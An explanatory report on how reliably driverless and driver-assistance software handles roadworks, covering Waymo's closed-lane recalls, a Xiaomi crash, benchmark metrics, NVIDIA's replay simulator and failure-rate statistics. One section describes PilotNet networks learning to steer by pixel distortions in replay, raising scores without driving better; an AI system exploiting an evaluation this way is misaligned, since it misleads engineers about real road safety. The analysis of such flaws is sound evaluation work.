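If the penalty for entering a closed lane is 20 and the software puts the probability that the lane is closed at 100 percent, the car brakes. If the software puts the probability at only 20 percent, the expected penalty falls to 4 and the car drives through the cones because the software failed to recognize the closure. If the engineers had set the penalty at 5, the car would drive through even at 100 percent, because they had given too little weight to staying out of closed lanes.

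Raising the penalty reduces both problems but causes unnecessary braking. With a penalty of 40, the car brakes hard whenever it estimates more than a 15 percent chance that the lane is closed, so it would sometimes brake on a busy freeway because of a stray cone beside an open lane. An absolute ban on crossing cones would be worse, since a car should knock over a cone if the alternative is to hit a person.

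The 13 entries happened on only three dates. Cars that run the same software will tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, whereas one human driver's misreading of a sign doesn't make the next driver misread it. Because the 13 entries may have involved as few as three closures, they are weaker evidence of how often the software fails at closures than 13 unrelated entries would be. Waymo also does not say how many other closures its cars handled correctly.

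CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* includes Elliot Slade's account of a ride with his fiancée in May, when their taxi drove through a construction zone. He recalled signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car sped up. It eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. In a car with driver assistance, someone at the wheel could have braked.

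The case is not evidence against end-to-end learning in particular. Waymo's cars use detailed maps as well as lidar and radar, so they had far more information than BB8's cameras could provide. Lidar can measure the position of a nearby cone to within a few centimetres, and the Bay Area cars evidently found the gaps between the cones, but they misinterpreted what the cones meant. A map may even make the cones harder to interpret correctly, because it shows the closed ramp as open until someone updates it.

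### A remedy that did not last

After the Phoenix entries, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes that improved its awareness of closures and its response to them. The seven Bay Area entries happened a month later, so either those changes did not cover this sort of closure or they were not yet working there. On 19 May, Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it had found and dealt with the root causes.

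The remedy that followed had several parts, according to NHTSA's amended copy of the recall report:

- Better recognition of freeway construction zones.
- A higher priority for construction zones relative to other hazards.
- Lower speed when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone.
- A better response to emergency vehicles in such zones.
- Operational changes to identify planned closures, and more help from remote staff for a car that enters one.

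The lower speed is sensible because it doesn't require the car to be certain. In the paving machine example, a car that had slowed to 50 km/h after entering the lane could stop in about 28 metres, well short of the machine. The list of planned closures is also useful, but only for closures that someone has announced and entered correctly.

Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June and had finished by 29 June. It began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, probably without public passengers, since Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that public rides returned on 29 July, in Phoenix. Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area were to follow. Waymo also ran the software through simulation and testing during the pause, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*.

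The entries started again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November three cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, in San Francisco, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder as it tried to pass highway patrol cars that were creating a traffic break, in which police hold back the vehicles behind them to clear the road ahead.

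On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" and, CBS News reported, noted that the new incidents had come after Waymo's corrective actions. Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It continued freeway testing with trained staff behind the wheel.

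On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes. According to Rivers, it covers 4,488 vehicles with either fifth- or sixth-generation systems, which appears to be the whole fleet. At the end of November Waymo was still working on the remedy, and its only protection against closed lanes was to keep its taxis off freeways.

The June software may have reduced the number of entries per mile, but the fleet's freeway mileage before and after the update isn't public. The traffic break also differs from a coned-off lane, because there are no cones and the closure moves. But the cars again drove into construction zones, which the June recall was meant to prevent. The simulation and testing in between evidently didn't include enough of the situations that the cars then met.

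Waymo said that the autumn incidents involved no injuries or collisions, which means that crash statistics can miss the problem entirely. The July report on the Phoenix restart cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found a crash rate for Waymo's cars in the city 76 percent lower than for human drivers, although the researchers cautioned that reporting rules make the comparison difficult. The report also lists four incidents on or near Phoenix freeways in federal data at the time of the recall, none of them in a construction zone. These figures are compatible with the fleet having driven into closed zones six times in April, because whether such an entry ends in a crash depends partly on where the workers are.

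### When an officer directs the traffic

Hand signals are harder than cones in one respect, because they don't stay in view. Waymo filed a second recall on the same day in November, for intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it followed a collision in which the car obeyed an officer who was then temporarily hidden from view. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less reliable source, gives more detail. On 8 May an officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then blocked its view of him, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that had come out from behind a large obstruction.

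If that account is right, the car had treated the signal as something that applied only while it could see the officer. A human driver treats it as an instruction that lasts until the officer waves them on. In software, the difference is between these two rules:

- Stop while an officer is signalling stop.
- After an officer signals stop, stay stopped until an officer signals go.

A policy that receives only the current frame can follow the first rule but not the second. Even a policy with a two-second history, such as Alpamayo-R1, would lose the signal if a lorry blocked the view for three seconds, unless it stored the instruction in some other way. A car following the second rule also needs a way to detect when the instruction has expired, because the officer may finish work without waving anyone on, and the car would then block the junction.

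Waymo completed its update for hand signals on 6 November, but there is some reason to wait for results before calling the problem solved. A stopped school bus, like a worker with a sign, closes a road that is physically open, and Waymo had already issued an update in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. NHTSA is now asking whether that update failed, and most of the violations it is reviewing happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to The Straits Times.

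### The Xiaomi crash of March 2025

With driver assistance, a person can correct the car's mistake if there is time. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 using its highway assistance crashed at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province, China, killing three university students. A crew had closed the car's side of the road and diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. The old lane still led straight ahead, so a car that followed it would hit the barriers.

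According to Xiaomi's published timeline, the car was travelling at 116 km/h when the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car. The driver took over about a second later. The car struck a concrete barrier two to four seconds after the warning, and the last speed Xiaomi could confirm before the impact was 97 km/h.

At 116 km/h a car covers about 64 metres in two seconds and 129 metres in four. A driver who reacts within one second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 106 metres to stop, so even a quick and forceful reaction might not have been enough. A driver who took the 2.5 seconds assumed earlier to look up and understand the scene would have needed about 155 metres. Detecting the barrier better would have helped, but the system could have slowed down much sooner if it had understood the diversion signs.

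The car was the standard version of the SU7, which has no lidar. Xiaomi said the car's automatic emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers. Emergency braking is a separate safety function, and makers often limit it to vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists to avoid false alarms. A driver could easily assume it responds to any solid obstacle.

Xiaomi was introducing end-to-end software around then, but apparently on better-equipped versions of the car. Like Waymo's recalls, the crash is therefore evidence that roadworks are difficult, not evidence about end-to-end learning. In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled about 117,000 standard-version cars because their highway assistance might not adequately recognise, warn of or handle some extreme situations.

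Four months after the crash, the Chinese car site Dongchedi tested the driver assistance of 36 production cars in six dangerous highway situations, including a construction site at night. No car passed all six, and the best two, both Teslas, passed five. The test was more independent than NVIDIA's demonstration, because an outside organisation chose the situations, whereas NVIDIA had chosen its own clips. HIMA, an alliance of carmakers that use Huawei's technology, publicly dismissed the test. The ranking is limited evidence of reliability, because a car that avoids a construction site in only half of its attempts still has an even chance of passing any one run. A pass also doesn't show that the car understood that the lane was closed, since it can avoid the obstacles by braking for a solid object.

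### What the roadwork datasets measure

Ordinary driving data contains few construction zones, so researchers have built datasets of them. ROADWork, from Carnegie Mellon University, consists of images and videos of work zones in American cities, with labels for objects such as cones, barriers, workers and signs. General-purpose vision models did badly on it. Training detectors on ROADWork raised their score for finding work-zone objects by 32.2 points on the usual 100-point scale.

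The dataset also tests navigation by asking a model to predict, from an image, the point a human driver was heading for and the path the driver took. When the researchers gave the models information about the work-zone objects, 53.6 percent of the predicted goals and 75.3 percent of the paths were within half a degree of the correct direction. This is a strict standard, about 44 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres, so a model can miss it without choosing a closed lane. The scores measure how precisely a model can reproduce a human driver's successful route, but they do not directly measure how often it would drive into the closed part of the site.

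Waymo's 2025 dataset for end-to-end driving comes closer to addressing that question. It contains 4,021 recorded segments of rare situations, including construction. Human raters score several possible paths for a scene, and a model's score depends on which of them its own path resembles. NVIDIA evaluated Alpamayo-R1 with the more common measure, the distance between the model's path and the human driver's.

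That distance can be misleading at roadworks. In the freeway example, suppose the lorry is far enough ahead for the human driver to continue at 105 km/h in the open lane. One model moves into the closed lane at the same speed, and after five seconds it is 3.7 metres from where the human driver would be. A more cautious model stays in the open lane but slows gently because of the cones, at 1.5 m/s², and after five seconds it is about 19 metres behind the human driver. Measured by distance, the cautious model's error is about five times as large, although a human rater would give its path the better score.

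## Testing a driving policy in replay, in simulation and on the road

Distance from a human driver's path can mislead on ordinary roads too. It is an open-loop measure, meaning that engineers compare the policy's output on recorded frames with what the human did. The policy's steering doesn't affect the frames that follow, so the measure doesn't capture how steering errors can build up or cancel out, as they can in a closed-loop test.

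### Low error and bad driving

Suppose two networks each steer a car along a straight road at 15 metres per second, and each misses the correct 1/r by 0.001 in every frame, so their mean squared errors are identical. The first errs left and right in alternate frames, and after three seconds its car is about a centimetre off its line. The second always errs to the left, and after three seconds its car is a metre off if nothing corrects the drift.

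In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured how well prediction error predicts driving. They trained 45 steering networks in CARLA, a simulator with virtual towns, and had them attempt sets of 25 trips. They compared the share of completed trips with the squared steering error on recorded frames. Among the half of the networks with the lowest error, the correlation's strength was only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

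Two of the networks had the same squared error, 0.0066, in a town they had not trained in, but one completed 1 of its 25 trips and the other completed 14. In another pair with similar errors, the main visible difference was that one network made a large, brief mistake in a turn. A mistake that lasts a few frames hardly changes an average over thousands of frames. The network that made it crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

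When Codevilla and colleagues added frames from two side cameras to the test recordings, the correlation between error and driving performance rose to 0.77, probably because these frames test whether a network can recover from a poor position. Even without the side cameras, using absolute instead of squared error raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.61.

Weighting the errors by speed did not help, which surprised the researchers. A likely reason is that the simulated driver slowed down for turns, so the weighting made errors in turns count for less.

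Zadok, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Explorations and Lessons Learned in Building an Autonomous Formula SAE Car*, also found only a weak link between a model's prediction error and how well it drove. They were preparing a student-built racing car for a competition on unfamiliar tracks marked by two rows of cones. They trained a modified PilotNet on about 220 minutes of simulated driving by three people and judged each version by how long it stayed on a simulated track.

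| Successive changes | Time before the car left the track |
|---|---|
| Original PilotNet design | 20 seconds |
| Random units switched off during training, and a different activation function | 3 minutes |
| Recordings of deliberate swerving added | 5 minutes |
| Speed, pedal positions and previous steering removed from the input | 6 minutes |
| Views from shifted camera positions added | 3 hours |

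The last change is a version of NVIDIA's augmentation. Human recordings contain few off-centre positions, so the error on them did not show how much this change had helped. The researchers report no correlation, so this is weaker evidence than the CARLA study.

The problem remains with newer models. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison with 82 variants of a more recent model, using longer simulated routes and a driving score that also penalises collisions and traffic violations. The two error measures that had correlated best with driving in the study by Codevilla and colleagues, at about 0.65, had correlations of only 0.56 and 0.22 in this one.

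Aich and colleagues did better by giving more weight to frames in which the model was uncertain. They estimated uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network and checking how much its output varied. Their measure reached 0.69 with this method and 0.80 with an ensemble. Some of the gain may come from fitting, because they optimised the weights that the measure uses to combine several errors.

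The method was also tested on small real vehicles. In one test, mechanical toys crossed in front of the vehicle, and the new measure was the best predictor of its driving. On longer outdoor routes, the ordinary average error predicted the driving score better than the new measure did.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven models and found no significant correlation between a model's distance from the human path and its closed-loop driving score. Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the paper also cites an experiment in which a simple network, given only the car's speed and acceleration, matched the best models on a standard open-loop test. A policy with no information about the road can do well on such a test because, in most recorded driving, the car keeps doing what it was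 already doing.

A lower prediction error is still a reasonable sign of progress when engineers enlarge one model. Wang and colleagues cite research at Waymo which found that, within one family of models, prediction error and closed-loop failures fall together as engineers add data and computing power. The relationship does not hold between different designs, so prediction error is a poor way to choose between them.

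### NVIDIA's replay simulator

NVIDIA's engineers tested each network in a closed loop before they took it on the road. Their simulator replayed recorded drives but changed the pictures to match the network's steering. Bojarski and colleagues described the procedure in 2016:

1. The engineers mark the centre of the lane in every frame of a recorded drive, because the human driver was not always in the middle.
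2. The simulator adjusts the first frame for any distance between the driver's position and the lane centre, and passes it to the network.
3. The network produces a steering command.
4. A mathematical model of the vehicle calculates where this command takes the car and which way the car then points.
5. The simulator shifts and rotates the next recorded frame to approximate the view from the new position, and passes it to the network. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat.
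6. If the car gets more than one metre from the lane centre, the simulator counts an intervention and puts the car back in the centre, pointing the right way.

Under this procedure, the network that always errs to the left would trigger an intervention after about three seconds if it did not correct its drift, while the one with alternating errors would keep driving without an intervention.

The one-metre limit was lenient on narrow roads. A car 1.9 metres wide that starts in the centre of its lane reaches the line after drifting 90 centimetres in a 3.7-metre lane, but only 55 centimetres in a 3-metre lane. By 2020 the engineers had labelled the lane boundaries and were counting a failure whenever a wheel touched one.

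Replay keeps the real glare and road textures, and it lets engineers return to the exact place where a car failed. But the simulated car can only follow roads that the human driver took. Other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever it does, so a lorry can't respond by braking or moving over if the car drifts towards it.

The 2016 test set contained about three hours and 100 miles of driving in Monmouth County, New Jersey. The engineers turned the number of interventions into a percentage called autonomy, on the assumption that a real intervention would take six seconds:

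autonomy = (1 − number of interventions × 6 seconds / elapsed time in seconds) × 100

With 10 interventions in 600 seconds, a person is in control for 60 of them, so autonomy is 90 percent.

A high percentage can still mean frequent interventions, and the percentage also depends on speed. A car that needs one intervention every 4 kilometres scores about 98 percent at 50 km/h but only about 96 percent at 100 km/h, because it covers the distance in half the time. Waiting at a red light would raise the score, since it adds time in which the car doesn't have to drive.

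### From 10 to 500 kilometres

The 98 percent autonomy figure for a typical local trip comes from a real drive from the engineers' office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands. If each intervention took six seconds, the driver had to take over once every five minutes on average, or about every 4 kilometres at 50 km/h. The driver would therefore have had to keep paying attention.

The car also drove 10 miles (16 kilometres) on the Garden State Parkway, a divided highway, without an intervention. The group later reported that early PilotNet averaged about 10 kilometres between failures in the centre lane of the same highway. If that average applied to this drive, the car had roughly a one-in-five chance of completing 16 kilometres without a failure.

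By 2020, Bojarski and colleagues reported an MDBF of about 500 kilometres on highways, or about five hours of driving at 100 km/h. They excluded splits, merges and anywhere else with navigation instructions more complicated than "follow the road". These exclusions matter because early PilotNet had sometimes swerved just before an off-ramp. Still, a fiftyfold increase within the easier domain would be a large improvement.

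The 500-kilometre average was probably measured in replay. The paper's graph of MDBF over time labels the values as coming from the Augmented Resimulator, the later version of the replay tool. The text never says that the average came from driving on the road, and it describes no road test long enough to establish it.

The 500-kilometre figure comes from simulation, but the paper's wording can give the impression that it was measured on the road. NVIDIA's *Researching and Developing an Autonomous Vehicle Lane-Following System* says in its summary that PilotNet can steer about 500 kilometres before "a human takeover is required". It also uses the word "disengagement", which usually refers to a takeover in a real car. The 10-kilometre figure appears to describe driving on the actual parkway, so the fiftyfold increase may compare a road result with a simulated one.

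Replay could make the car look worse or better than it was. A wheel touching a line counts as a failure in replay, but on an empty road a safety driver might let the car correct itself. But a real car can also fail in ways a recording can't reproduce, for example when another driver reacts badly to its movements.

The best road evidence is the 1,300-kilometre trip from Holmdel to North Carolina and back, which included stretches of heavy rain and night driving and needed only one highway intervention. The replay figure of one failure every 500 kilometres on average would mean two or three interventions on a trip of this length, so the result is consistent with it.

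The trip shows that PilotNet could follow highways for long distances in mixed conditions. At most one highway intervention can have happened in rain or darkness, but Bojarski and colleagues don't say how many kilometres were wet or dark. The count excluded takeovers on other roads and may also have excluded those at splits and merges.

The group also measured how closely the simulated car kept to the lane centre. Its precision score was 100 percent minus one point for every centimetre of typical (root mean square) deviation. PilotNet usually scored about 80 percent, or 20 centimetres, while human drivers scored about 66 percent, or 34 centimetres. A car is not safer than a person just because it keeps closer to the centre, since an average over ordinary driving is weak evidence about the rare moments when someone has to take over.

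### When replay scores rose and road driving got worse

Until 2019, versions of PilotNet that did better in replay also did better on the road, so the engineers relied on the replay score. In mid-2019 they added training data, adjusted the network's design and changed how they sampled the data. MDBF in replay kept rising, but the real car became less stable.

The first clue came from recordings of lane changes that the engineers had accidentally included in the replay tests. Networks trained only to stay in their lane made perfect lane changes where the human driver had. Nothing on the road could have indicated when to change lanes, so the information had to be coming from the simulator's pictures.

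The engineers traced it to the flat-ground assumption they used to shift images in both training and replay. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and the base of a lamp post is 20 rows of pixels below the horizon, the software simulates a sideways move of half a metre by shifting the base almost seven pixels. It leaves everything above the horizon where it was, so the post leans. The direction and size of the lean reveal how far the simulated car is from the recording car's path.

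In replay, a network can use this lean to steer, because it only has to move towards the position where posts look upright, which is where the human driver was. On a real road, posts look upright wherever the car is. A network that relied on the lean would therefore behave as though the car were already on the right path and fail to correct a drift.

Lamp posts were the most visible source, but not the only one. Bojarski and colleagues found the same behaviour with artificial images of a completely flat world, where nothing should lean. The networks had apparently learned to use pixel-level changes that people cannot see.

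The engineers had unintentionally selected for this fault, which they called "cheating" even though training rewarded it. They kept the changes that raised the replay score, and a network that followed the distortions scored higher without driving better.

To detect the fault, the group drove the same route on the Garden State Parkway twice, first near the left edge of a lane and then near its right edge. They ran each network in replay on both recordings. A network that steers by the road should take the same position in the lane both times, while one that steers by the distortions should move left in the first replay and right in the second.

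They expressed the difference as a score for "model affinity to perturbation artifacts", or MAPA:

MAPA score = ½ × | (y_L − y_average) / y_HL + (y_R − y_average) / y_HR | × 100%

Here y_L and y_R are the simulated car's average distances from the lane centre in the left-biased and right-biased recordings, and y_average is their mean. The human driver's average distances in the same recordings are y_HL and y_HR. Distances are positive to the left and negative to the right.

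In the paper's example, the human driver was 1 metre to the left in one recording and 1 metre to the right in the other. The network drove 0.5 metres to the left and 0.5 metres to the right, so y_average is zero:

½ × | 0.5/1 + (−0.5)/(−1) | × 100% = 50%

The network followed the human's position half of the way. If it had driven 0.3 metres to the left in both replays, y_average would be 0.3 and the score would be zero. The car would be badly centred, but not because of the distortions. A low MAPA score therefore rules out poor centring caused by the distortions, but it does not show that a network drives well.

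Networks trained on the human driver's path and tuned for a high MDBF in replay often scored above 50 percent. The engineers then trained on the labelled lane centre instead, and the scores fell below 5 percent.

Bojarski and colleagues explain that human drivers wander around the lane centre, which makes the distortions a less consistent guide to it. Drivers typically wander by about 20 centimetres, which suggests why the new target worked so well. With the old target, the distortions gave the correct path exactly, while the lane lines gave it only to within about 20 centimetres. With the new target, the lane lines gave the exact path and the distortions were off by the driver's deviation, so training began to favour the road over the distortions.

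The engineers also picked at random among recordings from several cameras, usually three, so that the same simulated position came with different distortions.

They report "excellent performance" on the road after the change but give no road MDBF from before or after it. The bias test is good evidence that they found the fault and largely removed it, but it does not establish that 500 kilometres in replay is equivalent to 500 kilometres on the road.

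### From a simulated track to a real one

When Zadok and colleagues moved their network from the simulator to the racing car, they had some problems that better images would not have prevented. The real steering mechanism took twice as long as expected to turn the wheels, so each correction came too late. The car kept leaving the track until the team found a speed it could cope with, 15 to 20 km/h.

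The network had also trained on simulated changes of light. In 77 percent of the data, a daylight cycle ran through the hours of a day in a few minutes, and about 10 percent of the images had artificial lens reflections. The team described the network as very robust to shadows and to the difference between day and night. But at certain times of day, the real sun dazzled the camera, and the team often had to stop the car.

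The car eventually completed stretches of 100 to 200 metres. At those speeds, 200 metres takes less than 50 seconds, compared with three hours in simulation. A direct comparison is unfair because the car might have continued on a longer track. The delay and the glare are more informative, because neither had appeared in the simulated results.

### Bench2Drive and what its scores mean

Researchers now often compare driving models on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced it because tests on replayed recordings did not fully reflect how well models drive. According to the *Bench2Drive* project page, its 220 routes cover 44 types of situation, 23 kinds of weather and 12 towns. Other vehicles in the simulation can react to the car being tested, unlike the recorded vehicles in NVIDIA's replay.

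Each model gets two main scores. The success rate is the share of routes it completes in time without breaking a traffic rule. The driving score multiplies the percentage of each route completed by a penalty factor for each violation, then averages the results over all routes. A car that finishes a route but hits another vehicle scores 100 × 0.6 = 60 for that route. If it also runs a red light, it scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

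In the results that Wang and colleagues collected, the model with the highest driving score, 89.15, has a success rate of 70 percent. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports a success rate of about 72 percent. These models are far better than some earlier ones, which completed about 15 percent of the routes, but they still fail on more than a quarter of them.

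The routes are only about 150 metres long, so all 220 add up to 33 kilometres. A model with a 70 percent success rate fails 66 of them, or one every 500 metres. PilotNet's figure was 500 kilometres, a thousand times as far, but a distance between failures means little without a description of what the car met along the way. Every Bench2Drive route contains a staged hazard, while PilotNet's figure came from following highways and excluded even splits and merges.

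Totals also hide large differences between skills. *Scene-Adaptive VLA* (2026) reports that the model SimLingo succeeded on 88 percent of the emergency-braking routes but only about 54 percent of those that required merging. A modified version improved by about 12 points at overtaking and got worse by about 8 at emergency braking, yet its average changed by less than 2 points.

Bench2Drive is also a limited test of unfamiliar places. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning* points out that the models have already seen the test towns during training, and compares the benchmark to a driverless service confined to a mapped area. *BLUE* (2026) supplements Bench2Drive with longer routes and with Fail2Drive, which has 100 standard routes and 100 rare, difficult ones.

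Wang and colleagues found that NAVSIM, a test that needs less computing, predicts the Bench2Drive ranking fairly well. NAVSIM scores the path a model plans for the next four seconds of a recorded scene on avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and other measures. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.90 across eight models. Bench2Drive's driving score correlated more strongly with progress alone (0.83) than with avoiding collisions (0.45), partly because nearly all the models scored about 98 percent or higher on avoiding collisions.

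The SafeDrive model ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because they also say that the Bench2Drive scores in this comparison exclude those penalties. Timeouts could still have contributed.

### Results by weather and light

Few of these tests show how much worse a policy drives in rain or darkness. NVIDIA published only totals. According to *BLUE*, Bench2Drive's standard breakdown of results is by merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and traffic signs.

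Sorting the existing Bench2Drive results by weather would not help much. The 220 routes cover 23 kinds of weather, so each kind has fewer than ten routes on average, and one more failure would lower its success rate by over ten points. The routes also contain different hazards, so a low score in fog could mean that fog is difficult or that the foggy routes happened to include harder merges.

The CARLA study by Codevilla and colleagues tested the same networks in two conditions. One network completed 23 of 25 trips at noon in clear weather, but only 14 in soft rain at sunset. Another completed 21 at noon and only 1 in the rain. These drops are large, but the noon trips took place in the town where the networks had trained and the rainy ones in a new town. Testing the familiar town in the rain and the new town at noon would have separated the effect of the town from that of the weather and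 light.

The scoring can also discourage sensible driving in bad weather. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes Bench2Drive's efficiency measure, which compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic at 20 points along the route. A car that slows in fog because it can't see far enough to stop would lose points if the simulated traffic didn't slow too. Bench2Drive reports efficiency separately from the driving score, so readers can see the trade-off. An older scoring method instead multiplies the driving score by 0.7 for each slow-driving violation.

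### Generated worlds

Some developers now use world models, networks that generate what a car's sensors would record next. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), from comma.ai, compares this approach with a simulator that shifts recorded images, much as NVIDIA's did. The paper discusses the limits of shifting images and predicts that world models will improve further with more data and computing power. It also reports that policies trained with either method can provide useful driver assistance on real roads. This is encouraging, but it is a weaker result than showing that a policy fails equally often in simulation and in traffic.

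The Waymo World Model, introduced in February 2026 and based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, generates both camera images and lidar data (Waymo, 2026). In one example, the simulation begins with a real recording of a vehicle driving the wrong way, then continues with generated images as Waymo's car avoids it. The simulated car can therefore take a path that no real car recorded. Engineers can also change the road layout, the weather and the time of day, which NVIDIA's replay tool did not allow.

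Simulation could provide the controlled comparison that the other tests lack. Engineers could test the policy on the same closed lane at noon, at night and in fog, with the same traffic each time, and count its failures. They could also test events that are too rare or dangerous to arrange on a road, such as a tornado.

Waymo calls the results "hyper-realistic", but images that look realistic may still test a policy poorly. Generated fog could look right to a person but hide a stopped car less than real fog does. The policy would then pass in simulation and fail on the road. NVIDIA's distorted images also looked good enough to its engineers, but they contained pixel-level cues that the engineers couldn't see.

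Using the same world model for training and testing creates a further risk. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo uses the generated worlds to train its driving technology on rare situations. A policy could learn regularities that exist only in those worlds, and testing it there would reward it for using them, as replay did in 2019.

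Waymo could check for this using real drives in which its software made mistakes. Engineers would recreate the seconds before each mistake in the world model, let the same software drive, and see whether it failed in the same places. They would also need to recreate drives that went well, because a simulator that makes the software fail everywhere would reproduce every real mistake too.

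## What a successful drive establishes about reliability

A film of a car driving through a construction site shows that the car's driving policy worked there at least once. It is very weak evidence of how often the policy fails, because a policy that fails at one in three construction sites still gets through the rest, and a film of one of those successes would look just like a film of a reliable car.

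Showing that something is possible can still be valuable. Bojarski and colleagues recall that when Muller and Flepp joined NVIDIA in 2015, it was an open question whether video paired with a driver's steering commands contained enough information to teach a network to steer a car. A few good drives answered it. But whether anyone should ride in such a car without a driver depends on how often it fails, and a few good drives are very weak evidence about that.

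### Why demonstrations overstate reliability

If early PilotNet had about a one-in-five chance of completing its 16-kilometre parkway drive without a failure, ten attempts would have about a 90 percent chance of producing at least one clean run. There is no sign that NVIDIA repeated the drive to get a clean run, but a viewer who sees one can't tell how many attempts came before it.

Editing has the same effect on a smaller scale. A car that needs help every five minutes on average will get through about 90 percent of 30-second stretches without any, so an editor can easily assemble several minutes of faultless driving. A company may also pick a route that it already knows the car can handle. When engineers retrain a network on the demonstration course, as NVIDIA did in Las Vegas, the drive mainly shows how well the network has learned that course.

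A safety driver prevents some crashes by taking over, so crash figures make the car look more reliable than it is. Counting interventions partly solves this, but a cautious driver will sometimes interrupt a manoeuvre that the car would have completed safely. Kalra and Paddock note in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, that developers analyse interventions afterwards to work out whether the car would have crashed. This analysis produces only an estimate, made by a company with an interest in the result.

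To measure a failure rate properly, engineers would have to settle on the software version, the way they choose routes and the definition of a failure before the first drive, and then report every attempt.

### What a clean drive rules out

If failures happen at random, at an average rate of λ per mile, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k failures in d miles:

P(k) = (λd)^k × e^(−λd) / k!

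For a drive without failures, k is zero and the formula reduces to

P(0) = e^(−λd)

A high failure rate makes a long clean drive unlikely. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which a clean drive would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

e^(−λd) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / d ≈ 3 / d

A clean drive shows at 95 percent confidence that the mean distance between failures (MDBF) is at least a third of the distance driven. NVIDIA's ten clean miles on the parkway in 2016 therefore rule out a car that fails every mile or two, but not one that fails every 3.3 miles, a rate of 0.3 failures per mile.

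The 95 percent describes how often the method works. If engineers used the method on many different cars, the limit would be too low for at most 5 percent of them. The 95 percent does not mean that a particular car has a 95 percent chance of being below its limit, since that chance also depends on what the engineers knew about the car beforehand.

A drive with one failure gives a range for the mean distance between failures (MDBF) instead of a single limit. NVIDIA's trip of 1,300 kilometres had one highway intervention. If such trips averaged 5.57 failures, the chance of one or none would be 2.5 percent, and if they averaged 0.0253, the chance of at least one would be 2.5 percent. Dividing the trip's distance by these two averages gives a 95 percent interval for the MDBF of about 233 to 51,000 kilometres. This interval includes the 500 kilometres that NVIDIA measured in replay, but it also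 includes 250 and 20,000 kilometres.

The confidence interval around a failure rate narrows only as failures accumulate. According to Kalra and Paddock, engineers need to observe about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 failures to estimate the rate to within 20 percent. That takes about 48,000 kilometres of driving for a car that fails every 500 kilometres, and ten times as far for a car that fails a tenth as often.

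### When the formula applies

These calculations assume that failures are independent. Waymo's 13 entries into closed freeway lanes probably were not, since they may have involved only three closures. When failures are grouped, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Successful drives may not be independent either. A commuter who covers the same 20 kilometres 100 times has driven 2,000 kilometres but tested the car on only 20 kilometres of road.

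The formula also assumes that the software stays the same. After an update, the old mileage is still some evidence about the new version, but nobody can be sure how much. An update may introduce a new fault or fail to fix the old one, as Waymo found when its cars entered closed lanes again after the June 2026 recall. Companies improve their software constantly, which is good for safety but makes the failure rate of the current version harder to measure.

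Finally, the conditions have to stay the same, because an average depends on the mix of driving behind it. Imagine a policy that fails every 1,000 kilometres on dry roads and every 10 kilometres on wet ones. If 1 percent of its driving is on wet roads, its MDBF is

1 / (0.99/1,000 + 0.01/10) ≈ 500 km

If the company moves the same car to a city where 20 percent of the driving is on wet roads, the MDBF falls to about 48 kilometres. The first figure was accurate, but someone who relied on it in the second city would badly overestimate the car's reliability.

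### Rain, darkness and roadworks together

The hardest conditions are rare, and combinations of them are rarer still. As an illustration with invented shares, let 10 percent of driving be in rain, 25 percent in darkness and 1 percent at roadworks, and let these be independent. The share of driving that combines all three is then

0.10 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.00025

so one million kilometres of ordinary driving contains only 250 kilometres of it. Even if the car drove all 250 without a failure, its MDBF there could be as low as 83 kilometres. Showing at 95 percent confidence that it is at least 500 kilometres would take about 1,500 clean kilometres, and therefore six million kilometres of ordinary driving. If the car failed once along the way, the requirement would rise to about 2,400 kilometres, or 9.5 million kilometres of ordinary driving.

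The car's overall mean distance between failures (MDBF) would barely reflect a problem. A policy that failed every 5 kilometres at rainy, dark roadworks and every 500 kilometres elsewhere would have an MDBF of 488 kilometres.

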